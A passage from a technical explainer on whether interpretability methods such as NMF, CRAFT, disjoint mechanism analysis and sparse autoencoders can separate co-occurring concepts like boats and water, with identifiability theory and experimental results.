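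For exactly two concepts, though, the relaxed condition is no weaker than separability. It also requires every concept to be absent from some pictures, at least 24 if there are 25 components. Checking the condition on a given dataset is computationally intractable in general, so researchers who apply NMF to large collections of activations will usually not know whether it holds.

### Rare pictures and noise

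In the running example, separating boat from water depends on the two photographs of boats on land, and NMF gives them very little weight. Suppose NMF finds **b** + 0.5**w** as the direction for boat, which is 27 degrees off. All the boats at sea still fit perfectly, and the error on the two boats on land adds only 0.4 to a total of 92, or less than half a percent. That is easy to miss when the overall error is large, and in the comparison by Fel and colleagues, NMF left relative errors of 0.57 to 0.75 on the three classifiers. A program that stops once its error has almost stopped falling may therefore leave water mixed into the boat direction.

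NMF can also merge concepts when it has too few components to represent every pattern separately. Suppose six of the 48 pictures with neither boat nor water show a tree, which adds a third perpendicular vector of length one. With only two components, NMF can keep water and boat separate and leave an error of 6.0 for the trees, or merge water and boat and leave an error of 5.8. It merges them because that error is smaller. Three components would recover all three concepts exactly, so the number of components can determine whether two concepts merge.

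A method could avoid this by estimating each direction from the pictures that show the concept most nearly on its own, but it would then depend heavily on those few pictures. If both boats on land are on trailers, the trailer becomes part of the direction for "boat".

### When activations can be negative

Many networks, including most language models, have activations that can be negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that plain NMF is unsuitable for these networks, and that researchers mostly use semi-NMF, which keeps the amounts non-negative but allows negative values in the directions. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies semi-NMF to the layers of language models that transform each word's activations separately.

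Semi-NMF lacks the outer limit that made the answer unique in the running example. Even with all 100 photographs, the directions **w** − 0.5**b** and **b** fit perfectly, with an empty lake being one unit of the first plus half a unit of the second. Any pair of directions that spans a wider wedge also fits. The two boats on land still rule out a boat direction that contains water, but they no longer rule out one that contains "minus water".

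Minimum-volume NMF restores uniqueness by choosing the narrowest cone that contains the data. On the 100 photographs, this gives **w** and **b**. Without the photographs of boats on land, it gives **w** and **w + b**, assuming the method scales its directions to the same size. That answer is unique, but **w + b** still merges two concepts, because the method treats the extremes in the data as the pure concepts.

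Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, proved when this approach tolerates noise. The ordinary scattered condition is not enough, because in some datasets that satisfy it, an arbitrarily small amount of noise moves the answer far from the truth. The data have to come closer to the corners of the cone. In their general theorem, doubling the number of components, with everything else fixed, divides the permitted noise by about 23. When nearly pure examples of every concept exist, doubling divides it by only about 3. The guarantee therefore weakens faster as components are added if such examples, like pictures of boats on land, are missing. These guarantees are for the worst case, and a factorization may do better in practice.

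### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), one of the best-known discovery methods, is based on NMF. It collects the pictures a classifier assigns to one class, takes random crops, enlarges them to full size and records their activations at one layer. It then factorizes these activations into 25 components. Unlike ACE's segments, the crops need no grey filling around them, because modern classifiers are often trained on crops.

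CRAFT selects pictures by the network's prediction, so the discovery data include misclassified pictures. These can help separate concepts that usually co-occur. If a classifier mistakes empty lakes for boats, the data will include water without boats. But if the classifier recognizes boats only by their water, it will never classify a boat on land as a boat, and the data will lack the examples needed to determine the direction for boat.

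Cropping separates concepts that occupy different parts of a picture. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found the engine and the blade, but also a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. It listed these separately even though they probably appear together in many of the photographs. But when a single crop contains both a hull and the sea, CRAFT adds the two together as **w + b**, because it averages each unit's activations over all positions in the crop. Averaging also makes exact zeros rarer, since one active position is enough to make the average positive, and the uniqueness of the factorization depends on zeros. ICE, an earlier method, factorizes the activations before averaging and so keeps the positions separate.

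One of CRAFT's examples shows how such patterns can explain a mistake. A network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were "dirt" and "ski pants", and Fel and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow. That would be context reliance, and it is a plausible explanation, but it assumes that the "ski pants" pattern represents only ski pants. If the crops usually showed trousers together with snow, the pattern could contain both, and snow or something pale on the ground might have led to the label.

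Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their factorization is not guaranteed to be unique, but find it reassuring that repeated runs gave similar results. Such agreement is weak evidence of uniqueness if the runs start from similar points. Gillis and Rajkó note that rerunning a factorization from different starting points can reveal that a solution is not unique, but cannot in general find all the solutions.

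The basic method is still in use. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) applies NMF to image patches, as CRAFT does, and builds a classifier from the concepts. It tries 6 to 16 components and favors the number at which each concept's top patches come mostly from one class. This could encourage merging of co-occurring concepts. Water appears with swans, bridges and swimmers, so a pattern for boat and water together will often look more specific to its class than a pattern for water alone. *FACE* (2025) instead changes the objective, adding a term that ties the reconstructed activations to the network's predictions.

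### Amalgamation and recursion

Sometimes the concepts have already blended in the layer that the method examines. By the last layer, a classifier must be able to separate its classes with flat boundaries. Fel and colleagues argue that the activations for one class therefore move closer together through the layers, approaching a single vector for the class. Along the way, separate concepts within the class blend, which they call amalgamation. A pattern from a late layer may then match crops that seem to have nothing in common.

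When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT decomposes it recursively. It takes the 10% of crops that contain most of the concept, computes their activations at an earlier layer and applies NMF again. The process can continue through further layers and produces a hierarchy of concepts for each class. Fel and colleagues illustrate it with the class "parachute", which CRAFT breaks into several concepts before breaking one of them into three sub-concepts at an earlier layer. They number the sub-concepts instead of naming them, so the example shows that the pattern can be divided but doesn't establish what the pieces are.

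The tests of recursion involved 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who do not. In one experiment, participants saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different concept of the same class. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In another, they saw a crop and chose whether it fitted the original concept or the sub-concept better.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
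| Found the intruder, original concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement in finding intruders was statistically significant for the non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for the experts (p = 0.18). Both experts and non-experts clearly preferred the sub-concepts, but dividing almost any collection of pictures into groups of more similar pictures should produce the same preference. For example, if CRAFT divided pictures of boats at sea into sailing boats and motor boats, a picture of a sailing boat would fit the sailing-boat group better than the original collection, but both new groups would still combine boat and water.

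A separate experiment tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied pictures with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers to new pictures. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, people with CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time in the last session, compared with 72.7% for people with ACE's explanations and 62.9% for people without explanations. For two species of fox, CRAFT's explanations did not help, and accuracy was 49.4% with them and 58.8% without. The husky and wolf result is impressive, but explanations that merge concepts can also help people predict. Someone who believes that a network responds to "boat on water" will predict its answers well as long as nearly all the boats in the pictures are on water.

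### Concepts that share every example

Recursion works best when the late layer blends things that appear in different crops. For example, a crop of open sea and a crop of a hull may produce nearly the same activations in a late layer because both are evidence for a boat. The top 10% can then include crops of each kind. If an earlier layer still represents sea and hull in different directions, a second factorization can separate them because it has pure examples of both.

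If boat and water appear together in every crop, going back a layer doesn't add crops with only one of them. Each crop's activation at the earlier layer is still the sum of a water component and a boat component. If their proportions never vary, the co-occurrence is complete, and no factorization can separate the two. Varying proportions help somewhat. If some crops have three times as much water as boat and others have three times as much boat as water, NMF can narrow down the direction for water, but a direction with a third as much boat as water would still fit perfectly.

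Selecting the top 10% can even make the problem worse by removing the examples that would separate the concepts. In the 100 photographs, NMF finds a single merged direction on which a boat at sea scores 1.41, an empty lake 0.74 and a boat on land 0.67. The top ten photographs therefore all show boats at sea, and the selection excludes the 12 that could separate boat from water in the second factorization. Including photographs with intermediate scores would restore them.

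Even a successful separation describes only the earlier layer. If the late layer encodes boat and water together, the merged pattern was accurate there, and the sub-concepts only show what was combined to form it. To find out how much each sub-concept contributed to the boat score, an experimenter would have to change them one at a time at the earlier layer, where they are still separate.

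## Recovering dependent concepts without labels

NMF recovered water and boat from the hundred photographs because some showed water without a boat, others showed a boat without water, and neither concept could be present in a negative amount. A problem is identifiable when assumptions like these guarantee that a method finds the true components. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) made identifiability a minimum requirement for concept discovery. They argue that if a method can't recover components known to have generated the data, there is little reason to trust it when the components are unknown.

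Let *z* list the true amounts of *K* components in a picture, such as water and boat. A generating process *G* turns *z* into the picture *x*, and the network turns *x* into activations *a = h(x)*. A discovery method returns a matrix *M*, one row per concept, and *Ma* lists the amounts it reports. The method identifies the components if, for every possible *z*,

*Ma = PSz*.

Here *P* is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the concepts, and *S* is a diagonal matrix with nonzero diagonal entries, which only rescales them. A method may list boat before water or double all the boat amounts, and it doesn't have to name the concepts, but it may not report "water plus half the boat" as a concept.

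Such a matrix exists only if the network encodes the components along linearly independent directions, so Leemann and colleagues assume that *a = Dz* with an invertible matrix *D*. In the running example, the columns of *D* are **w** and **b**. If a network encodes boat and water along the same direction, no such *D* exists and no *M* can separate them.

### Why complete co-occurrence defeats every method

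Suppose boat and water always appear together in equal amounts *t*. The activations are then *t*(**w + b**), where **w** and **b** are the directions for water and boat. For any vector **d**, the directions **w + d** and **b − d** have the same sum, so they would produce the same activations. A method that uses only the activations must therefore give the same answer for every **d**, and that answer can be right for at most one of them. More photographs don't help, because their activations all lie on the same line.

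*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) describes this as a loss of degrees of freedom. In an electrical circuit, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A description that leaves out the other two may lose no information, and the data alone can't show which description is right. Similarly, if boats and water always appear together in the data, a single pattern for "boat on water" describes that data well. The pattern becomes a problem when someone uses it to predict what the network will do with a boat on a trailer.

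Even if the data contain a few exceptions, which Mueller and colleagues consider enough in theory, a method still needs an assumption that favors **w** and **b** over other directions that fit, such as "boat at sea" and "boat on land".

### What PCA and ICA guarantee

PCA identifies the components if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions of equal length. Any rotation other than a reordering or a change of sign would introduce correlations, so the solution is unique apart from those changes. If two variances were equal, rotating those two components would leave them uncorrelated, and PCA could return any mixture of them. Leemann and colleagues consider perpendicular encoding unlikely in practice.

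ICA allows any invertible *D*, but the components must be statistically independent, and at most one may have a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Gaussian components are restricted because independent ones with equal variances form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. With other distributions, mixing the components creates dependence that can be detected. Neither theorem covers boat and water, because they are correlated.

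### Disjoint and independent mechanisms

Leemann and colleagues replaced these assumptions about how often concepts occur with assumptions about which pixels they affect. Their tool is the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. The Jacobian of the generating process, *J_G*, has a row for each pixel and a column for each component, and each entry gives the change in the pixel when the component increases slightly. In disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), no pixel may respond to more than one component:

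*|J_G|ᵀ |J_G|* is diagonal,

where the bars make every entry positive. The affected pixels can differ from picture to picture, so a boat may be anywhere in the frame.

Nobody knows the process that generates real photographs, but researchers can compute the network's Jacobian, *J_h*, which gives the change in each activation when a pixel changes. Leemann and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the network is a faithful encoder, meaning that it preserves the components (*a = Dz*) and its activations don't change when pixels change in ways the components could not have caused. They prove that if the rows of *MJ_h* then respond to disjoint sets of pixels, *M* identifies the components.

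Suppose a picture has one sea pixel and one hull pixel, and a network's first activation is sea plus hull while its second is hull alone. The Jacobian has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which overlap on the hull pixel. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which do not overlap. This calculation does not depend on how often boats appear on water, so in principle one photograph of a boat at sea would be enough to separate the two concepts. The method can do this because it uses the network's response to small changes in the pixels, which a list of activations does not contain.

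In practice, DMA searches for *M* by gradient descent on the loss

*L(M) = E ‖N(MJ_h) N(MJ_h)ᵀ − I‖²*.

*N* makes all entries positive and scales each row to length one, and *I* is the identity matrix. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared entries, and *E* is the average over pictures. Each off-diagonal entry of the product measures how much two concepts overlap in the pixels they respond to. In the two-pixel example, the loss is 1 before the subtraction and 0 after it.

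Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) is less strict. It leaves out the absolute values and requires only that *J_Gᵀ J_G* is diagonal, so two components may affect the same pixels as long as the products of their effects add up to zero.

This weaker requirement needs an extra condition. In an example from Leemann and colleagues, a sky divided into "left sky" and "right sky" could equally be divided into "lower sky" and "upper sky". In a sky of two pixels, brightening the left or the right one has the effects (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are orthogonal, but so are the effects of changing overall brightness, (1, 1), and left–right contrast, (1, −1), so IMA can't distinguish the two pairs. A second picture in which the left sky covers two pixels and the right sky one would rule out the second pair, because its effects there, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), are not orthogonal. The condition therefore requires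 two pictures between which the components' effects change in size by different factors.

### Boats, water and zebras

Boats and water satisfy the disjointness assumption quite well if the components are the brightness of the sea and the brightness of the boat's paint. They satisfy it less well if one component is the boat's size, because a growing boat covers water, and an edge pixel showing both boat and water responds to both the boat's size and the sea's brightness. Reflections and wakes also create overlap.

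The assumptions about the network may be a bigger problem. If a boat classifier doesn't need information about water, a late layer may have discarded most of it, and then the encoder is not faithful. Real networks also respond to pixel noise that no nameable component would cause. Finally, the theorems assume equal numbers of components and activations, but a typical layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, and nobody knows the number of concepts.

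An object and its texture violate the disjointness assumption because they affect the same pixels. For example, suppose four pixels on a zebra lie alternately on light and dark stripes. One component is the animal's overall brightness, with the effect (1, 1, 1, 1), and the other is the contrast of its stripes, with the effect (1, −1, 1, −1). These components overlap on every pixel, so the correct answer has a loss of 2. But their sum affects only the light stripes, and their difference affects only the dark stripes. DMA would return "brightness of the light stripes" and "brightness of the dark stripes", with a loss of 0, so a low loss is not evidence that the assumption was true.

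IMA gives no guarantee for this pair either. If the light and dark stripes cover equal areas, the two effects are orthogonal but always equal in size, as with the left and right sky. If the areas differ, the effects are not orthogonal.

### Experiments with known components

Leemann and colleagues first tested the theorems on two sets of artificial images. In the first, three bars changed colour and a fourth moved up and down, which satisfies DMA's assumption but not IMA's extra condition. In the second, a single bar changed colour, width and vertical position, which satisfies IMA's assumptions but not DMA's. Each method recovered the components perfectly on the set that met its assumptions and failed on the other.

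The main experiments used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with six components: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's shape, size and orientation. The team resampled the scenes so that two components became correlated, and trained four kinds of variational autoencoder on them. These networks compress a picture into a few numbers and reconstruct the picture from them. All four kinds are designed to give each component its own number. The team then applied the discovery methods to those numbers.

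They measured success with the DCI disentanglement score. It is 1 if each discovered concept helps to predict only one true component, and 0 if each helps to predict all of them equally. These are the results when the colours of the floor and the background were correlated:

| Network | Its own coordinates | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
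| FactorVAE | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| DipVAE | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |

DMA had the highest score in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and correlated pair. Its largest gain over the network's own coordinates was 29%, from 0.497 to 0.641, but in that case it gained only 12% over ICA. These scores cover all six components, which hides part of the improvement. On just the two correlated colours, the new methods raised BetaVAE's score from 0.58 to 0.74 and 0.87.

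The exception was FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size. Its own coordinates scored 0.712, while DMA scored 0.556 and IMA 0.595. The largest gain, from DMA on BetaVAE with correlated floor and background, depended on a long optimization. With 8,000 steps instead of 20,000, DMA scored 0.472, slightly worse than the network's own coordinates. Most other scores changed little with the shorter optimization.

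Evaluating a method on correlated data can give a misleading score. Joshi and colleagues show that the DCI score falls when components are correlated, even if a method has recovered them perfectly. Leemann and colleagues avoided this by training on correlated pictures and scoring on uncorrelated ones. But Joshi and colleagues also found that the score can stay at its maximum of 1 after a method has lost nine of ten components.

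With Gaussian components, BetaVAE began to deteriorate above a correlation of 0.5. DMA and IMA scored about 0.145 higher than BetaVAE up to a correlation of 0.85, beyond which their advantage disappeared. Leemann and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have merged the two components at such high correlations. The correlation between boat and water, 0.77, is below 0.85, although the experiment used continuous amounts rather than presence and absence.

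On photographs of a moving robot arm, one of the two new methods came first in only 7 of 12 cases. For BetaTCVAE, the network's own coordinates did better than both methods on all three correlated pairs. The networks reconstructed the arm and the small objects poorly, so their activations may not have contained the information.

### Results for a classifier

Autoencoders have to preserve everything in a picture, whereas a classifier needs only the information that separates its classes. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with six activations on Shapes3D, using eight classes defined by the object's colour, shape and orientation and the wall's colour. They varied the strength of the correlation between two of the colours using a parameter *s*. A smaller *s* means a stronger correlation, and *s* = ∞ means none.

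| Method | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.15 | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own coordinates | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| PCA | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.343 |
| ICA | 0.409 | 0.309 | 0.311 | 0.652 |
| IMA | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.333 | 0.266 |
| DMA | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.392 | 0.369 |

Without correlation, ICA was far ahead at 0.652, as its theorem predicts. With correlation, ICA's score roughly halved and DMA came first, but all the methods scored poorly, and DMA's best score was only 0.435. Its lead over ICA was also small at the strongest correlation. Leemann and colleagues think this case becomes easier because two strongly correlated components behave almost like one.

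The choice between ICA and DMA therefore depends on whether the concepts are correlated, which people without labels usually don't know. Results can be much worse whichever method is wrongly chosen. On uncorrelated Shapes3D pictures, DMA lowered FactorVAE's score from 0.651 to 0.385, though the results varied a lot between runs.

### Birds without a ground truth

The last experiment used a classifier trained on photographs of 200 bird species, with 512 activations in the layer examined. Nobody knows the true components of these photographs. Instead, the team compared the discovered concepts with 312 attributes that people had annotated, such as wing colour and beak shape. For each concept, they took the attribute whose values across species had the highest rank correlation with it. These are the averages over the best 1, 10 and 30 concepts:

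| Method | 1 concept | 10 concepts | 30 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.789 | 0.602 | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.515 | 0.442 | 0.390 |
| ACE | 0.623 | 0.579 | 0.527 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.655 | 0.596 | 0.545 |
| IMA | 0.657 | 0.601 | 0.535 |
| DMA | 0.701 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

PCA's top concept matched an attribute better than DMA's, but PCA fell behind as the number of concepts grew. With 30 concepts, DMA led ConceptSHAP, another discovery method, by only 0.014. DMA's first concept was easy to understand, with white birds at one end and black birds at the other.

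This comparison can't show whether DMA separates concepts that occur together. If white wings and white bellies usually occur in the same species, a concept that merges them will correlate well with both, and the better match counts as a success. Choosing the best of 312 attributes also makes fairly high correlations likely by chance. Leemann and colleagues report that PCA and ICA did not do much better than random directions, and describe the evaluation as a first attempt.

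### When every combination is possible

Another way to relax independence is to make assumptions only about which combinations of concepts can occur, not how often. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) assumes that any value of one component can occur with any value of the others, even if some combinations are rare. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) gives a causal reason for this assumption. A common cause, such as a photographer's preference for harbours, can make boats and water correlated without making any combination impossible.

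The hundred photographs meet this condition because all four combinations of boat and water occur. The wrong directions **w** and **w + b** fail it because the amount of **w** is then −1, 0 or 1 and the amount of **w + b** is 0 or 1, which allows six combinations, but only four occur. For instance, no picture has an amount of 1 for both. Despite the correlation of 0.77, **w** and **b** are the only pair of directions (up to order and scale) that meets the condition.

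But if the two photographs of boats on land are missing, the true concepts also fail the test, because "boat without water" never occurs. As with NMF, the result depends on those two photographs. If the activations are noisy, a program may not be able to tell a rare combination from an error.

### Comparing classes

In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that comparing labelled classes can identify concepts even if nobody has labelled the concepts themselves. Their theory requires that the picture determines the concepts, that the class-dependent concepts are independent of one another within a class, and that the fitted model uses no more connections between classes and concepts than the true one. It also requires some technical conditions that ensure enough variation in the data. The concepts don't have to be directions or affect separate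 pixels.

For any two classes, the concepts found in only one are then separable from all the concepts of the other. Suppose the class "boat" involves boats and water, and the class "lake" involves only water. Comparing the two classes yields an amount of boat that doesn't depend on water, but the recovered amount of water may still depend on the boat. NMF gave the same result when no photograph showed a boat on land.

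To recover every class-dependent concept, Zheng and colleagues require a condition they call structural diversity. Each concept must have a group of classes in which exactly one class has the concept, and it must be the only concept that all the other classes in the group lack. The concept of a boat meets this condition with the classes "boat" and "lake". The concept of water would need another class, such as "boat on a trailer", which has boats but no water. The guarantee is also weaker than *Ma = PSz*, because each recovered amount may be any invertible function of the true one, not just a multiple.

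Methods such as ACE and CRAFT search one class at a time, so they can't make these comparisons between classes. Adding classes helps only if they differ in the concepts to be separated. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all share features such as "barks" and "furry", which a learner could not separate by comparing breeds. It is also doubtful that boats and water are independent within a class, since a close-up of a hull shows little of the sea.

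In experiments on artificial data, Zheng and colleagues found that models recovered the concepts better when the data met the structural conditions. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each true concept with a recovered one and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues show that this score approaches 1 for strongly correlated concepts even when the recovered ones are mixtures. In the hundred photographs, for example, two patterns with the strengths "2 × water + boat" and "water + 2 × boat" would score 0.97. Concepts that depend on the same classes are usually correlated over the whole dataset, so correlation may have raised some of Zheng and colleagues' scores.

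The real pictures had no ground truth, so the team changed one recovered concept at a time and looked at the reconstructed image. For pullovers, the sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width changed recognizably. In photographs of faces, some concepts remained entangled. Because the team trained new generative models, these experiments show which concepts can be recovered from pictures and class labels, but not which ones an existing classifier uses.

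### A common framework

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, describe many of these results with one theorem. They split every model of the activations into two parts, a distribution of concepts and a rule that turns concepts into activations. Two models can explain the same activations with different concepts only if one set of concepts can be transformed into the other without violating the assumptions about either part. The concepts are identifiable if the only such transformations reorder or rescale them.

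For ICA, the rule is linear, which allows every invertible linear transformation. Requiring the concepts to be independent with variance one leaves only rotations and reflections. Also requiring that at most one concept has a Gaussian distribution leaves only reorderings and changes of sign.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, all the permitted concept distributions must assign zero probability to the same sets of concept values. Second, the rules may include noise, but only from one fixed process applied after a continuous function that always gives different results for different combinations of concept values.

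Squires and Ravikumar also apply the theorem to sparse dictionary learning, the classical problem behind sparse autoencoders. In this problem, there may be more concepts than activations, but at most *s* concepts are present in any input. The concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if every set of 2*s* concept directions is linearly independent. Otherwise, some combination of at most 2*s* directions would add up to zero, so two different combinations of at most *s* concepts could produce the same activations.

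This result doesn't require independent concepts, so boats may appear on water 95% or even 99.9% of the time. But the version that Squires and Ravikumar prove requires every combination of up to *s* concepts to have nonzero probability, including each concept alone. This condition fails if two concepts always occur together, or if one never occurs without the other. With 16,384 concepts, as in SynthSAEBench, there are more than 134 million pairs, and many of them may never occur in real data. Recovery may still be possible without some of these pairs, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

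The theorem also assumes that the model is correct and that the exact distribution of the activations is known, which would take unlimited data. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when no model in the chosen class fits. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition on 2*s* directions during training. A researcher can check it afterwards, but an exact check is computationally intractable in general, so in practice they would have to use simpler tests that can confirm the condition only in some cases.

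## Sparse autoencoders and correlated features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a fixed number of latents and a limit on how many can be active at once. If either number is too small, the dictionary with the lowest error mixes co-occurring concepts.

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns the activations *a* into a list of latent activations *f*, and a decoder, which turns *f* back into an approximation *â*:

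*f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)*

*â = W_dec f + b_dec*

Each latent has a row in *W_enc*, which determines when it fires, and a column in *W_dec*, which is its concept direction. The two vectors *b* are constant offsets called biases, and the function *σ* sets most latents to zero. Training minimizes the loss

*L = ‖a − â‖² + λS(f)*,

where *S* penalizes activity and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the standard version, *S* is the sum of the latent activations (an L1 penalty). TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the *k* most active latents for each input. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of *k* per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. Many SAEs also have an extra loss term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

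### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* studies the smallest possible SAE, which has one latent. The activations contain two concepts, represented by perpendicular unit vectors. The main concept, **m**, is present in 25% of inputs, and the frequency of its companion, **c**, varies by experiment. Ideally, the latent would represent **m** and ignore **c**.

Squared error favours something else. Suppose the latent fires exactly when the main concept is present. The SAE can't tell whether the companion is there too, so the guess with the lowest squared error is the companion's average amount. That average is P(**c** | **m**) when the latent fires and P(**c** | no **m**) when it doesn't. The decoder bias can supply the second amount on every input, which leaves the latent to supply the difference:

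*companion in the latent = P(**c** | **m**) − P(**c** | no **m**)*

| Relationship | P(**c** given **m**) | P(**c** given no **m**) | Companion in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hierarchical (**c** only with **m**) | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The trained SAEs largely behaved this way. With independent concepts, the latent contained none of the companion, and the bias contained 0.2 of it. In the hierarchical case, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the companion as of the main concept, slightly more than 0.2 because the encoder had also mixed the two. With anti-correlated concepts, the latent contained a negative amount of the companion. *Feature Hedging* calls this mixing "hedging" because the latent is spread over both concepts, like a hedged bet.

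In the hundred photographs, a boat appears in 80% of those with water and 4% of those without. A single latent that fires for water would therefore contain 0.76 of **b**.

The loss itself shows why a little mixing always pays when the concepts overlap in this way. In another test, the main concept appears alone in 30% of inputs and with its companion in 10%, and the SAE uses the same direction to encode and decode. A latent equal to **m** has an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses the companion every time. Tilting the latent towards **c** by an angle *θ* changes the error to

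*0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)*.

For small angles, the first term grows with the square of *θ*, while the second falls in proportion to *θ*, so a small tilt reduces the total error. The error is lowest at 17 degrees, where it is 0.07. If the main concept instead appears alone in 10% of inputs and with its companion in 30%, the best angle is 40 degrees, close to an equal mixture of the two concepts.

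A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only in the positively correlated case. Adding the companion to the encoder in that case makes the latent fire when the companion appears alone, and the penalty reduces those extra firings. The other two cases have no extra firings to reduce, because in a hierarchy the companion never appears alone, and in the anti-correlated case the encoder contains a negative amount of the companion.

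With a second latent, the SAE had as many latents as concepts and learned both correct directions in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with a weak penalty. Correlation caused errors here only when the SAE had fewer latents than concepts.

### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so *Feature Hedging* measures hedging indirectly. If a latent contains part of a concept that has no latent of its own, giving that concept a latent should remove that part from the first one. The experimenters trained SAEs on 250 million tokens (pieces of words), added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million. They also continued training a copy on the same text without adding latents.

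They then compared the old decoder directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is the average size of the difference along the new latents, minus its size along 64 random directions. The measure uses the decoder because absorption, a different error, changes the old latent's encoder but not its decoder.

The experiments used two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was especially high in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as the dictionaries grew but did not reach zero in any SAE. The choice of layer made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, possibly because the penalty discourages mixing positively correlated concepts, as in the small example.

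The hedging degree is useful for comparing SAEs, but it doesn't measure how much of a latent belongs to other concepts. It also rises with the number of latents added, up to about 250. Some of the change in an old latent's direction could come from new latents taking over examples it used to cover, even if it had represented a single broad concept.

In one case, the experimenters added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to represent links to style sheets in the code of web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction represented "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for linking style sheets but also for linking icons and other files. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently included part of the direction for style sheet links, the concept that most often occurs with "rel".

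### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent doesn't fire on inputs where a more specific latent does. For example, an SAE might have a latent for US cities that doesn't fire for New York or Detroit, because each has its own latent. The specific latent's direction then includes "US city" as well as the particular city.

The sparsity penalty causes this. In the version of the photographs where every boat is on water, 42 pictures show a boat at sea and 8 show empty water. The directions **w** and **b** reconstruct everything, and so do **w** and **w + b**. With **w** and **b**, each boat picture needs two active latents, and the L1 penalty totals 92. With **w** and **w + b**, each picture needs at most one. When the merged direction is scaled to length one, its latent fires at 1.41 on the 42 boat pictures, and the penalty totals about 67.

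Training therefore favors a "water" latent that does not activate on 42 of the 50 pictures with water. Its decoder direction is exactly **w**, and the pictures that activate it most strongly show water, so inspecting them would not reveal the problem. The error is in the encoder, which has a negative weight on the boat direction that switches the latent off.

Wider SAEs can also add latents for combinations of concepts that have no strict hierarchy. In the original hundred photographs, a third latent for "boat on water" would reduce the total number of active latents from 92 to 52, although **w** and **b** already reconstruct every picture. *Feature Hedging* cites a similar warning from Demian Till that an SAE may learn a latent for "red triangle" in addition to those for "red" and "triangle".

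| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | squared error with too few latents | pressure to use few latents |
| Relationship between the concepts | any correlation | one implies the other |
| Does the companion have its own latent? | no | yes |
| Error in the general latent | it contains some of the companion | it is silent when the companion is present |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | less hedging | more absorption |

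Making the dictionary narrower to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents in total and still mix concepts if too few can be active at once. The average number of active latents is called L0, and researchers often treat it as a free choice between simpler explanations and lower error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of concepts present.

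Suppose an SAE has two latents for the hundred photographs but can use only one per picture. With the correct directions, **w** and **b**, it fails to reconstruct one concept in each of the 40 pictures of boats at sea, for a total squared error of 40. If it replaces **b** with a direction proportional to **b** + 0.98**w**, the error falls to just under 1. The "boat" latent now represents boats on water, even though the dictionary has enough latents to represent each concept separately.

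Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in larger artificial datasets. In one, five concepts had perpendicular directions, and an average of two concepts were present at a time. The first concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were not correlated with one another. The SAE learned all five directions when an average of 2 latents were active. When the average was 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each included some of the first concept's direction. This direction was mixed in with the opposite sign when the correlation was reversed, and was not mixed in when there was no correlation.

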